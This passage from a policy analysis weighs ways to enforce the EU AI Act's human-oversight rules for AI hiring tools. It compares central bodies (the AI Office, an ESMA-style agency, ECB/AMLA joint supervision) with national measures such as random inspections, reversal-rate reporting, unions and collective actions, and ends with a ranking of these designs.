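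Appeals do not necessarily delay improvements. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's corrective measures on 15 July 2026. That was about seven months after the fine, and X was still contesting the decision in court. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted Temu's plan in October. Acceptance shows only that the Commission thinks a plan could work, and Temu had four months to produce a first interim assessment.

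### Pressure from other governments

Critics can object that the Commission is a political body. It proposes EU laws, negotiates trade agreements and promotes European industry, while data protection authorities are independent of government by law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who announced the AliExpress fine, is responsible for "tech sovereignty" as well as enforcement. The Commission also proposed postponing the rules that its AI Office would enforce.

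The US government has put public pressure on the Commission by announcing that it will join X's attempt to overturn its €120 million fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. This matters for the AI Act because the Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems that model developers build themselves, and most of the leading developers outside China are American. The Commission therefore oversees the companies most likely to be the subject of a trade dispute.

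The Commission can answer that it still fined Google €890 million, and that every DMA fine so far has been against an American company. According to Peers, nearly half of the companies it supervises most closely under the DSA are not American, so the law does not single out American companies. National regulators face economic pressure too. Ireland's economy depends heavily on the companies its data protection authority supervises.

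Outsiders cannot easily tell whether pressure has changed any decision. X's fine is much smaller than those on the two Chinese marketplaces, which might reflect caution towards Washington or a less serious breach, and three fines are too few to show which. Pressure would also have most of its effect by keeping the Commission from opening cases, and unopened cases do not appear in any statistics. The record does rule out the stronger claim that the Commission dares not fine American companies. Delay remains a reasonable worry, since the AI Act sets no deadline and an office that wanted to avoid an argument could keep investigating.

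### Too few people for the work

The AI Office is small, with about 140 staff, fewer than the 220 at the Irish data protection authority in 2023. Stan reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. The Office's responsibilities grow whenever the Commission designates another very large platform or search engine, as it did in August 2026 when it designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

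Taking over national cases as well would quickly overwhelm the AI Office. Data protection authorities receive 100,000 or more complaints each year. If complaints about high-risk AI reached only 1% of that number, the Office would have about seven a year to handle for each member of staff, even counting those who never work on high-risk systems.

Lawmakers recognised the problem but did not solve it. The amended Act entitles the Office to adequate resources, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the people who set the EU's budget still decide how much the Office gets. The Office can charge a company that broke the rules the full cost of the investigation, but only after doing the work. The DSA gives the Commission a steadier source of income, because very large platforms pay an annual supervisory fee.

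The Office can also appoint outside experts or borrow specialists from national authorities, if those authorities agree. This could work well for a few difficult cases, but it would not create new specialists, and national authorities are short of them too. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents takes deep expertise and expensive institutions that governments are struggling to provide. With a central office, the EU could at least pay for one good testing laboratory instead of 27 weak ones. That seems a better argument for central enforcement than any difference in speed, but the EU would have to fund the laboratory first.

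### Seeing what recruiters do

Even with a large office in Brussels, the Commission could not easily see how an employer in Porto uses its hiring tool. It would not know whether recruiters have 20 seconds or five minutes for each applicant, or whether a manager objects when recruiters reverse a rejection. A local inspector speaks the language and can visit, then come back a month later.

The DSA suggests a partial solution. In the case about scam advertisements, the Commission used complaints that the Irish, Czech and Austrian authorities had passed on. National AI authorities could likewise pass complaints to the AI Office, which can also ask them to carry out inspections on its behalf. If authorities in five countries reported that recruiters using the same tool almost never changed its scores, the Office would have good grounds to examine the tool's design.

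But everyone who uses Facebook sees roughly the same reporting button, so the Commission can gather much of its evidence online, whereas conditions for recruiters differ between employers. Marcelin described the Commission's original plan for the Omnibus as further centralisation. The final law centralised the supervision of some providers but left nearly all employers to national authorities. The Commission could therefore improve enforcement of providers' duty to design tools that people can oversee, but enforcement of employers' duty to give those people time, training and authority would depend on national authorities as much as before.

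### An independent EU agency

Moving enforcement from the Commission to an agency would address the worry about political pressure most directly. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI, mainly as a source of expertise. In its 2023 position on the AI Act, Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but the final Act put the Office inside the Commission. Even Parliament's version would mostly have coordinated and advised national authorities, without replacing them.

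The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) is an example of an agency that enforces rules itself. Since 2011 it has supervised all credit rating agencies in the EU, whatever their home country, and they pay for this through fees. ESMA can fine them, but its fines have been modest. In 2019, for instance, it fined three companies in the Fitch group just over €5 million in total for breaking rules on conflicts of interest.

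There are few rating agencies and their work is specialised, so one supervisor can get to know them all. A supervisor might also get to know the larger providers of hiring software, but could not get to know all the employers that use it.

The EU's Court of Justice has also limited, since a 1958 judgment, how much discretion EU institutions can hand to other bodies. In 2014 it allowed ESMA to ban certain risky trades in an emergency, because the law set clear conditions for such bans. The requirement that human oversight be "effective" is much vaguer, so an AI agency with the power to fine would probably need either more precise rules than Article 14 contains or the Commission's approval for its most important decisions. Needing that approval would bring back some of the political influence that the agency was meant to avoid.

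### Joint supervision

Two systems in finance combine central and national supervision. The older one covers banks. Since November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, mostly those with assets above €30 billion. These banks, about 110 in total, hold more than 80% of the area's banking assets. National authorities supervise some 2,000 smaller banks, but the ECB can take over supervision of any of these if it thinks this necessary. A joint team of ECB and national staff supervises each large bank, usually under a coordinator from another country. Banks pay for the ECB's supervision through fees that total more than €600 million a year.

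The EU created the newer one, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), after several scandals in which national supervisors had missed or failed to act on warnings, including one at the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. AMLA opened in Frankfurt in July 2025. From 2028 it will directly supervise up to 40 high-risk financial groups that operate in at least six member states, using joint teams similar to those in banking. National authorities will supervise the rest, but if one of them persistently fails to deal with serious problems at a firm, AMLA can ask the Commission to transfer supervision of the firm to AMLA.

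| Design | Central body's cases | Who pays | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Systems built by the model's developer or inside very large platforms | EU budget, plus costs recovered from offenders | No known case on human oversight |
| Independent agency (ESMA) | All credit rating agencies | Fees from the agencies | Direct supervision since 2011, with modest fines |
| Banking (ECB) | The largest banks, and others it takes over | Fees from the banks | Fewer bad loans, but criticism from auditors |
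| Money laundering (AMLA) | Up to 40 high-risk groups | Fees and the EU budget | None yet, direct supervision starts in 2028 |

The banking record is encouraging but hard to interpret. At the banks the ECB supervises directly, bad loans fell from over 7% of all loans in 2015 to about 2% in 2022. The ECB pressed banks to reduce them, but the economy also recovered and many banks sold their bad loans to investors. Even a well-funded central supervisor can be reluctant to escalate. In 2023 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how EU institutions perform, found that the ECB had not been demanding enough with the riskiest banks and had been slow to use stronger measures when weaknesses persisted.

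A joint system for hiring tools could borrow AMLA's rule on where firms operate. Suppose a Dutch company sells its CV-ranking tool in seven countries. A joint team would examine the tool's design once, while each national authority visited a few employers and tested their recruiters with the same set of planted errors. If recruiters missed most of the errors in all seven countries, the cause would probably be the design. It would more likely be training or workload if recruiters missed most of them at only a few employers. No authority, including the AI Office and the Dutch regulator, could make that comparison alone, because each has only part of the evidence.

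The power to take over neglected cases could be just as valuable. GDPR enforcement is uneven mainly because some authorities choose to do little, and the AI Act has no remedy for this beyond legal action by the Commission against the member state. A central body that could take over a provider's case would give a passive authority a reason to act, since few regulators like having a case taken from them.

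The banking model fits employers much less well. The ECB can cover most of the market by supervising about 110 banks, but the EU has roughly 50,000 companies with 250 or more staff, and many smaller ones also use hiring software. Fees could also be a problem. A charge of €100,000 a year would be negligible for a large model developer but could ruin a small software firm, so fees would have to depend on turnover.

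Of these designs, joint supervision of widely sold tools looks the most promising, because it would combine a central laboratory with inspectors who can visit employers, but it would take years to set up. The Commission proposed AMLA in July 2021, and direct supervision is due to start about six and a half years later. If the Commission proposed an equivalent for AI in mid-2027, at the same pace it would begin supervising its first providers around the start of 2034.

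## Which national reforms and private remedies could help?

National governments can improve the supervision of employers without waiting for a new European body, because they choose their own authorities, budgets and inspection plans. Unions, consumer groups and individuals also already have several ways to act.

Governments have less freedom to add new duties. According to its recitals, the AI Act prevents member states from restricting the use of AI unless it expressly authorises them to. However, Article 2(11) lets them use laws or collective agreements to give workers more protection when employers use AI. A national parliament could therefore require employers to record how recruiters review an AI tool's output, though lawyers could argue over whether a job applicant counts as a worker.

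### One authority or many

In *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, a submission to the Irish government, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) say the main advantages of a single AI authority are that it could build up expertise in one place and that companies would not have to approach several regulators that might contradict each other. Sector regulators know their own fields better but are harder to coordinate. They also point out that the GDPR built on principles from an earlier directive, while nobody has comparable experience of protecting fundamental rights through product rules.

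For hiring tools, a single authority looks better. Supermarkets, hospitals and law firms all recruit, and expertise in medical devices or telecoms does not help an inspector judge whether a recruiter can overrule a ranking. If a country split 30 hiring cases a year among 15 authorities, each would get two, too few to learn much from. One authority handling all 30 could compare employers that use the same tool.

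The main risk is that a single passive authority would leave the whole country without enforcement, as the Dutch record on GDPR fines suggests. Dividing the work among sector regulators would not remove this risk, because each employer would still normally answer to only one of them. Involving the labour inspectorate might be a better safeguard, since its staff already visit workplaces without waiting for complaints. No country has yet enforced the oversight rules under either design, so the case for a single authority has not been tested in practice.

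### Data protection authorities as AI Act enforcers

In July 2024, the European Data Protection Board recommended that governments consider appointing its members, the data protection authorities, to do this work for most Annex III systems. It cited their independence and their experience with AI's effects on fundamental rights.

The AI Act takes this approach for the EU's own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees under both laws. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, the Supervisor, Wiewiórowski (2026), told members of the European Parliament that many early commentators had read this as a suggestion to national governments. Several governments followed it, but others did not, mainly because of the scope of "the market" that the authorities must supervise.

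The best argument for using data protection authorities is that they will examine many of the same employers anyway. They can investigate a CV-ranking tool under the GDPR even if it is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules, so one visit could cover both laws. They will also have to learn to judge human oversight. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, makes them responsible for enforcing a rule that companies such as Uber must have enough competent people with the authority to override automated decisions.

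The obvious objection to having data protection authorities enforce the AI Act is their GDPR record. They rarely issue fines, their enforcement is uneven, and their duty to handle every complaint could lead them to leave AI cases until last. The EDPS has tried to avoid this problem by creating an AI Act unit organisationally separate from its data protection work. It moved officers from other units and hired more with extra money from the EU budget. A national authority would need similar protection for its AI staff, and rules on when the two teams may share confidential information.

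If data protection authorities were appointed to enforce the AI Act, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) would still not settle disputes between them. Wiewiórowski says the Board "does not have any role" in enforcing the Act. In their joint opinion on the Omnibus, EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked only for an advisory role and observer status on the European AI Board, to keep EU-level test environments consistent.

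A data protection authority that already inspects employers on its own initiative, as Italy's does, seems better suited than a telecoms regulator to enforce the oversight rules in hiring. Where the data protection authority has been passive, a new agency may be the safer choice.

### Deadlines that protect the evidence

The GDPR's new time limits, such as 15 months for a draft decision, apply only to cross-border data protection cases. A market surveillance authority could already adopt similar limits for its own complaints procedure, but only a national law would make them binding.

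For hiring cases, the first deadline would matter most, because employers are allowed to delete a tool's logs after six months. If an applicant complains three months after her rejection and the authority takes four months to consider the complaint, the logs may be gone. A rule that the authority must request copies within four weeks of any plausible complaint would require little work and could preserve evidence the case needs.

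Deadlines can also make an authority avoid difficult work. If the 15 months start when it opens an investigation, it may never open one that needs a blind second review of hundreds of applications. The period could instead start when the complaint is filed, with one extension for complex cases and a duty to give written reasons for not investigating. That would recreate some of the burden that complaints place on data protection authorities, so the duty should perhaps cover only complaints that include some evidence. The first draft decisions under the GDPR's new limits are not due until autumn 2028, so nobody yet knows whether such deadlines work.

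### Shared experts and shared tests

Small authorities do not need their own specialists for every case, because the AI Act creates a scientific panel whose experts can advise them. Under the European Parliament and Council's Omnibus, any fees that member states pay for this advice must match the rate the Commission pays. But the panel deals mainly with general-purpose models, and its members may know little about recruitment.

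Expertise helps only if inspectors use it, as New York's experience showed. According to DLA Piper, the city's enforcement department has since promised interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. An authority could go further by requiring inspectors to record why they closed a case without expert advice.

Joint inspections would suit an employer that uses the same tool in several countries. The GDPR has allowed joint operations since 2018, but authorities seem to have used them rarely. These operations require inspectors with different languages, schedules and legal powers to work on one case.

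Authorities could get much of the benefit by sharing one set of planted errors, translating it, and making their own visits. The law already allows this, though each authority would still need the employer's cooperation or a national legal basis to run the test.

### Inspections without complaints

An inspection plan addresses one of the GDPR's most serious weaknesses, its dependence on people knowing that software helped make decisions about them. New York's hiring law had the same weakness. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a blog repost of a New York State Comptroller newsletter, reports that the city had particular trouble finding breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI. An inspection plan therefore has to include employers that have not disclosed any use of AI.

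The EDPS started by asking EU institutions to list their potentially high-risk AI systems. It published the results and found more systems in security and justice and in employment than in other areas, so it knew where to supervise first. A national authority could send large employers a similar questionnaire.

Answers to a voluntary survey still need checking. Before the bans on certain AI practices took effect in 2025, the EDPS asked the institutions to look for and report any such practices, and none reported any. They may well have had none, but an institution that had overlooked one would also have reported none.

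Even a modest inspection programme would be informative. An authority could pick 100 large employers at random and spend three days on each, checking notices, training and whether recruiters have the power to change a ranking. It could then spend 15 days on each of ten employers, testing whether recruiters catch planted errors. This would take 450 working days, less than a year's work for three full-time inspectors. If 30 of the 100 employers had failed to notify applicants, the national rate among large employers would probably be between about 22% and 40%. No GDPR regulator has an equivalent figure for automated decisions.

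Random selection is the only way to learn how common breaches are. The checks will burden some employers who have done nothing wrong, and employers will object to this, but three days is short for a large company. Market surveillance authorities already have the power to inspect without a complaint, so they could run these checks under existing law if they had the funding and decided to do so.

### What the public register will show

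The AI Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems, and most of it is open to the public. The table takes the database's contents from the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page and the access rules from Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, a reprint of the law.

| System | Who must register | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk hiring tool | Provider | Purpose, type of data, operating logic, countries of sale, instructions for use |
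| Listed tool that the provider considers not high-risk | Provider | Purpose, exemption claimed, whether it is still on sale |
| High-risk tool used by a public body | Provider and public body | Also summaries of the fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments |
| High-risk tool used by a private employer | Provider only | Nothing about the employer |
| High-risk tool for policing or migration | Provider and public body | Nothing, because the entries are in a non-public section |

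The instructions for use may be the most valuable item because they will show a union which oversight measures the provider expects employers to take. The union could then ask a particular employer whether it has taken them.

The register will not show which private employers use a tool. Registration is voluntary for deployers outside the public sector, according to a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, and few have a reason to register. The register will probably also omit tools that are exempt because they were on the market before December 2027, which limits its usefulness in the first years.

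The Omnibus also reduced the information that providers must register about tools they judge not to be high-risk. The Commission had proposed ending registration of these tools altogether. The EDPB and EDPS objected that this would encourage providers to claim exemptions wrongly to avoid public scrutiny. Lawmakers kept the registration but deleted two entries: a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk, and the list of countries where it is available. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the old wording of both.

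As a result, a Portuguese inspector cannot filter this part of the register for tools sold in Portugal, and outsiders can see which exemption a provider claims but not why. Lewis and colleagues asked in their submission who would check such claims and left the space for an answer blank. The inspector can still request the provider's written assessment. She can also search the entries for recruitment tools, since a tool that profiles applicants can never qualify for the exemption. This desk search could be one of the cheapest checks available.

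Public bodies' summaries would make a missing impact assessment easy to spot, but a published summary can still describe oversight that nobody carries out. Disclosure is also limited when agencies report their own AI tools, as they do in New York City, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city's latest annual list was the longest so far, which may reflect better reporting, more AI, or both. Inspectors could compare such lists with purchasing records.

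### Reporting reversal rates and review times

Employers could report once a year how many of a hiring tool's recommendations recruiters reversed and how long they spent on each case. These figures would show far more about oversight than a register entry. A reversal rate alone proves little, but an authority could use it to decide where to investigate.

Suppose 20 employers use the same CV tool and their recruiters reverse 6% of its rejections on average. One employer reports eight reversals in 8,000 rejections, while the average rate would produce 480. That gap justifies a visit from the authority, even though the employer may just get unusually many unqualified applicants. The authority would not need a complaint to find the gap.

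The EU's Digital Services Act already requires most online platforms to publish how many moderation decisions they reversed after complaints and the median time they took to decide those complaints. Companies can therefore count reversals at scale, although these figures cover appeals rather than the first human check.

If employers had to publish their own figures, many would try to improve the figures without improving their oversight. A manager could tell recruiters to reverse a few rejections at random or to leave each application open for a minute. Other employers might publish nothing, as those with bad audits may have done in New York. It would be better for employers to report their figures confidentially to the authority, and for the authority to set no target rate and publish only totals for each tool. A few inspections that test whether recruiters catch planted errors would deter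 employers from manipulating their figures.

Compulsory reporting needs legislation. A member state could probably introduce it for workers under Article 2(11), with less legal risk for internal promotions than for outside applicants. The Commission could start without a new law, because the Omnibus requires it to issue guidelines on employers' duties under Article 26. Guidelines that recommended recording review times would not bind employers, but an employer that kept no such records would find it harder to show that its oversight was adequate.

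### Unions and works councils

Recruiters who oversee AI hiring systems are often best placed to notice when that oversight is poor. A recruiter with ten seconds for each application knows that she isn't reviewing it properly, and a union can raise this as a workload complaint. If she reports a breach of the AI Act, EU whistleblower law protects her against retaliation. Such reports could provide evidence from inside a company, which data protection authorities rarely get.

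German works councils, the elected bodies that represent a company's staff, have some of the strongest rights. In companies with more than 20 employees, the employer must inform the works council before each hire and show it the application documents, including those of rejected candidates. The council could therefore compare a hiring tool's rejections with the applications. If the council has to assess an AI system, German law treats an outside expert as necessary, so the employer normally has to pay for one.

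Existing staff may not care much about outside applicants, only a minority of German workplaces have a works council, and staff representatives in many other countries have weaker rights. But works councils are most common in large companies, which are also likely to use ranking tools, and staff who apply for internal posts may be ranked by the same software. The AI Act does not set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload per recruiter, but a collective agreement could, and unions can negotiate such agreements now.

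### Lawsuits by groups and individuals

Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act. The Act includes a provision adding it to the laws covered by Directive (EU) 2020/1828 on representative actions (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and the Omnibus brought that provision into effect in July 2026. Matheson's *The Representative Actions Directive and the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* describes the Directive's aim as letting consumers join together to protect their interests. An approved organisation can ask a court to stop a practice without proving that anyone lost money, and the court can order the company to disclose evidence.

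This could work well against a lender whose staff never question a credit score, because the borrowers are consumers. It probably would not cover job applicants, since the Directive defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession. Some countries allow wider collective actions, as the Dutch case over Uber's pay system shows. Other governments could extend their own procedures to job applicants, but they would need to pass a national law to do so.

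Individuals can bring **damages claims**, but the AI Act itself gives no right to compensation. A rejected applicant could rely on the GDPR, which covers financial and non-financial harm, or on discrimination law. In either case, she would struggle to show that careful review would have changed the result. Compensation can also be small. German law caps it at three months' pay for discrimination if the applicant would not have got the job anyway. In 2022, the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI and to prove that a breach caused the harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

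Making claims easier would put more pressure on employers, but it would also give them more reason to hide bad results, as in New York. A law that strengthened claims should therefore leave employers worse off if they hide bad results than if they disclose them.

**Equality bodies** can sometimes act when no victim is known. In a 2008 Belgian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer's public statement about not hiring people of a certain origin was direct discrimination, even though nobody had identified a rejected applicant. Many equality bodies can also support victims in court. They can send pairs of matching applications that differ only in name or age, without the employer's consent or access to the tool. Such a test can show that the process as a whole discriminates, but not whether the recruiter, the tool or both are responsible. It also cannot reveal careless review that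 harms all groups equally.

### Turning an explanation into a complaint

The Article 86 right to an explanation could give these claims the evidence they lack. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for companies, notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

BEUC proposes that people first request an explanation, then complain to the market surveillance authority if the answer suggests a breach. It argues that the explanation must let people recognise a lack of effective human oversight. Article 86 covers the "role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure", so a rejected applicant can reasonably ask whether a person reviewed the decision and could have changed it. It is less clear whether she can also ask how long the review took.

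Few people will ask for an explanation, and employers can send standard replies to those who do. BEUC proposes that employers should explain important decisions without being asked, and give reasons within a short, fixed time if they refuse a request. It wants guidelines first, and legislation if the guidelines fail. Guidelines could clarify what a good explanation contains, but only legislation could create a binding deadline.

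The GDPR takes precedence where it and Article 86 would both apply, so an applicant cannot tell which law to use, which may depend on whether a recruiter really made the decision. She should cite both laws in one letter. A union could supply a template and collect the replies, because 200 identical explanations from one employer would give an authority better evidence than one alone.

### Which designs would help most

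The ranking is a judgement about hiring. Designs rank higher if they would show what recruiters actually do, reach many employers and start before about 2030.

| Rank | Design | Is it possible under current law? | Main reason for its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspections without complaints | Yes | Reach employers that disclose nothing |
| 2 | Unions and works councils | Yes, with rights that vary by country | Have information from inside the company |
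| 3 | Reports on reversals and review times | Compulsory reporting needs a law | Would direct inspectors to the worst cases |
| 4 | Shared experts and tests | Yes, though planted errors may need a legal basis | Make inspections more reliable |
| 5 | One capable authority for hiring, in some countries the data protection authority | Yes, usually by national law | Builds experience but does not ensure action |
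| 6 | Explanations followed by complaints | Yes, in practice from December 2027 | Depend on applicants asking |
| 7 | Equality bodies | Yes | Effective, but only against discrimination |
| 8 | Deadlines | Yes, but binding ones need a law | Speed up only the cases that authorities open |
| 9 | Public registers and impact assessments | Yes, but private employers are not covered | Describe tools better than they describe oversight |
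| 10 | Collective actions and damages | Partly; applicants may need a law | Slow, and breaches are hard to link to harm |

Inspections come first because several of the other designs depend on them. Employers have little reason to report accurate reversal rates if no inspector visits, and a union's evidence leads to a penalty only if an authority acts on it. The order of the next three designs is less certain. In a country with weak unions, compulsory reports would probably matter more than staff representatives.

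Governments have put much of their effort into choosing an authority, but that choice ranks only fifth because GDPR regulators with similar powers have behaved very differently. For credit scoring, collective actions would move up to third or fourth, since borrowers are clearly consumers and lenders keep detailed records of whom they refused.
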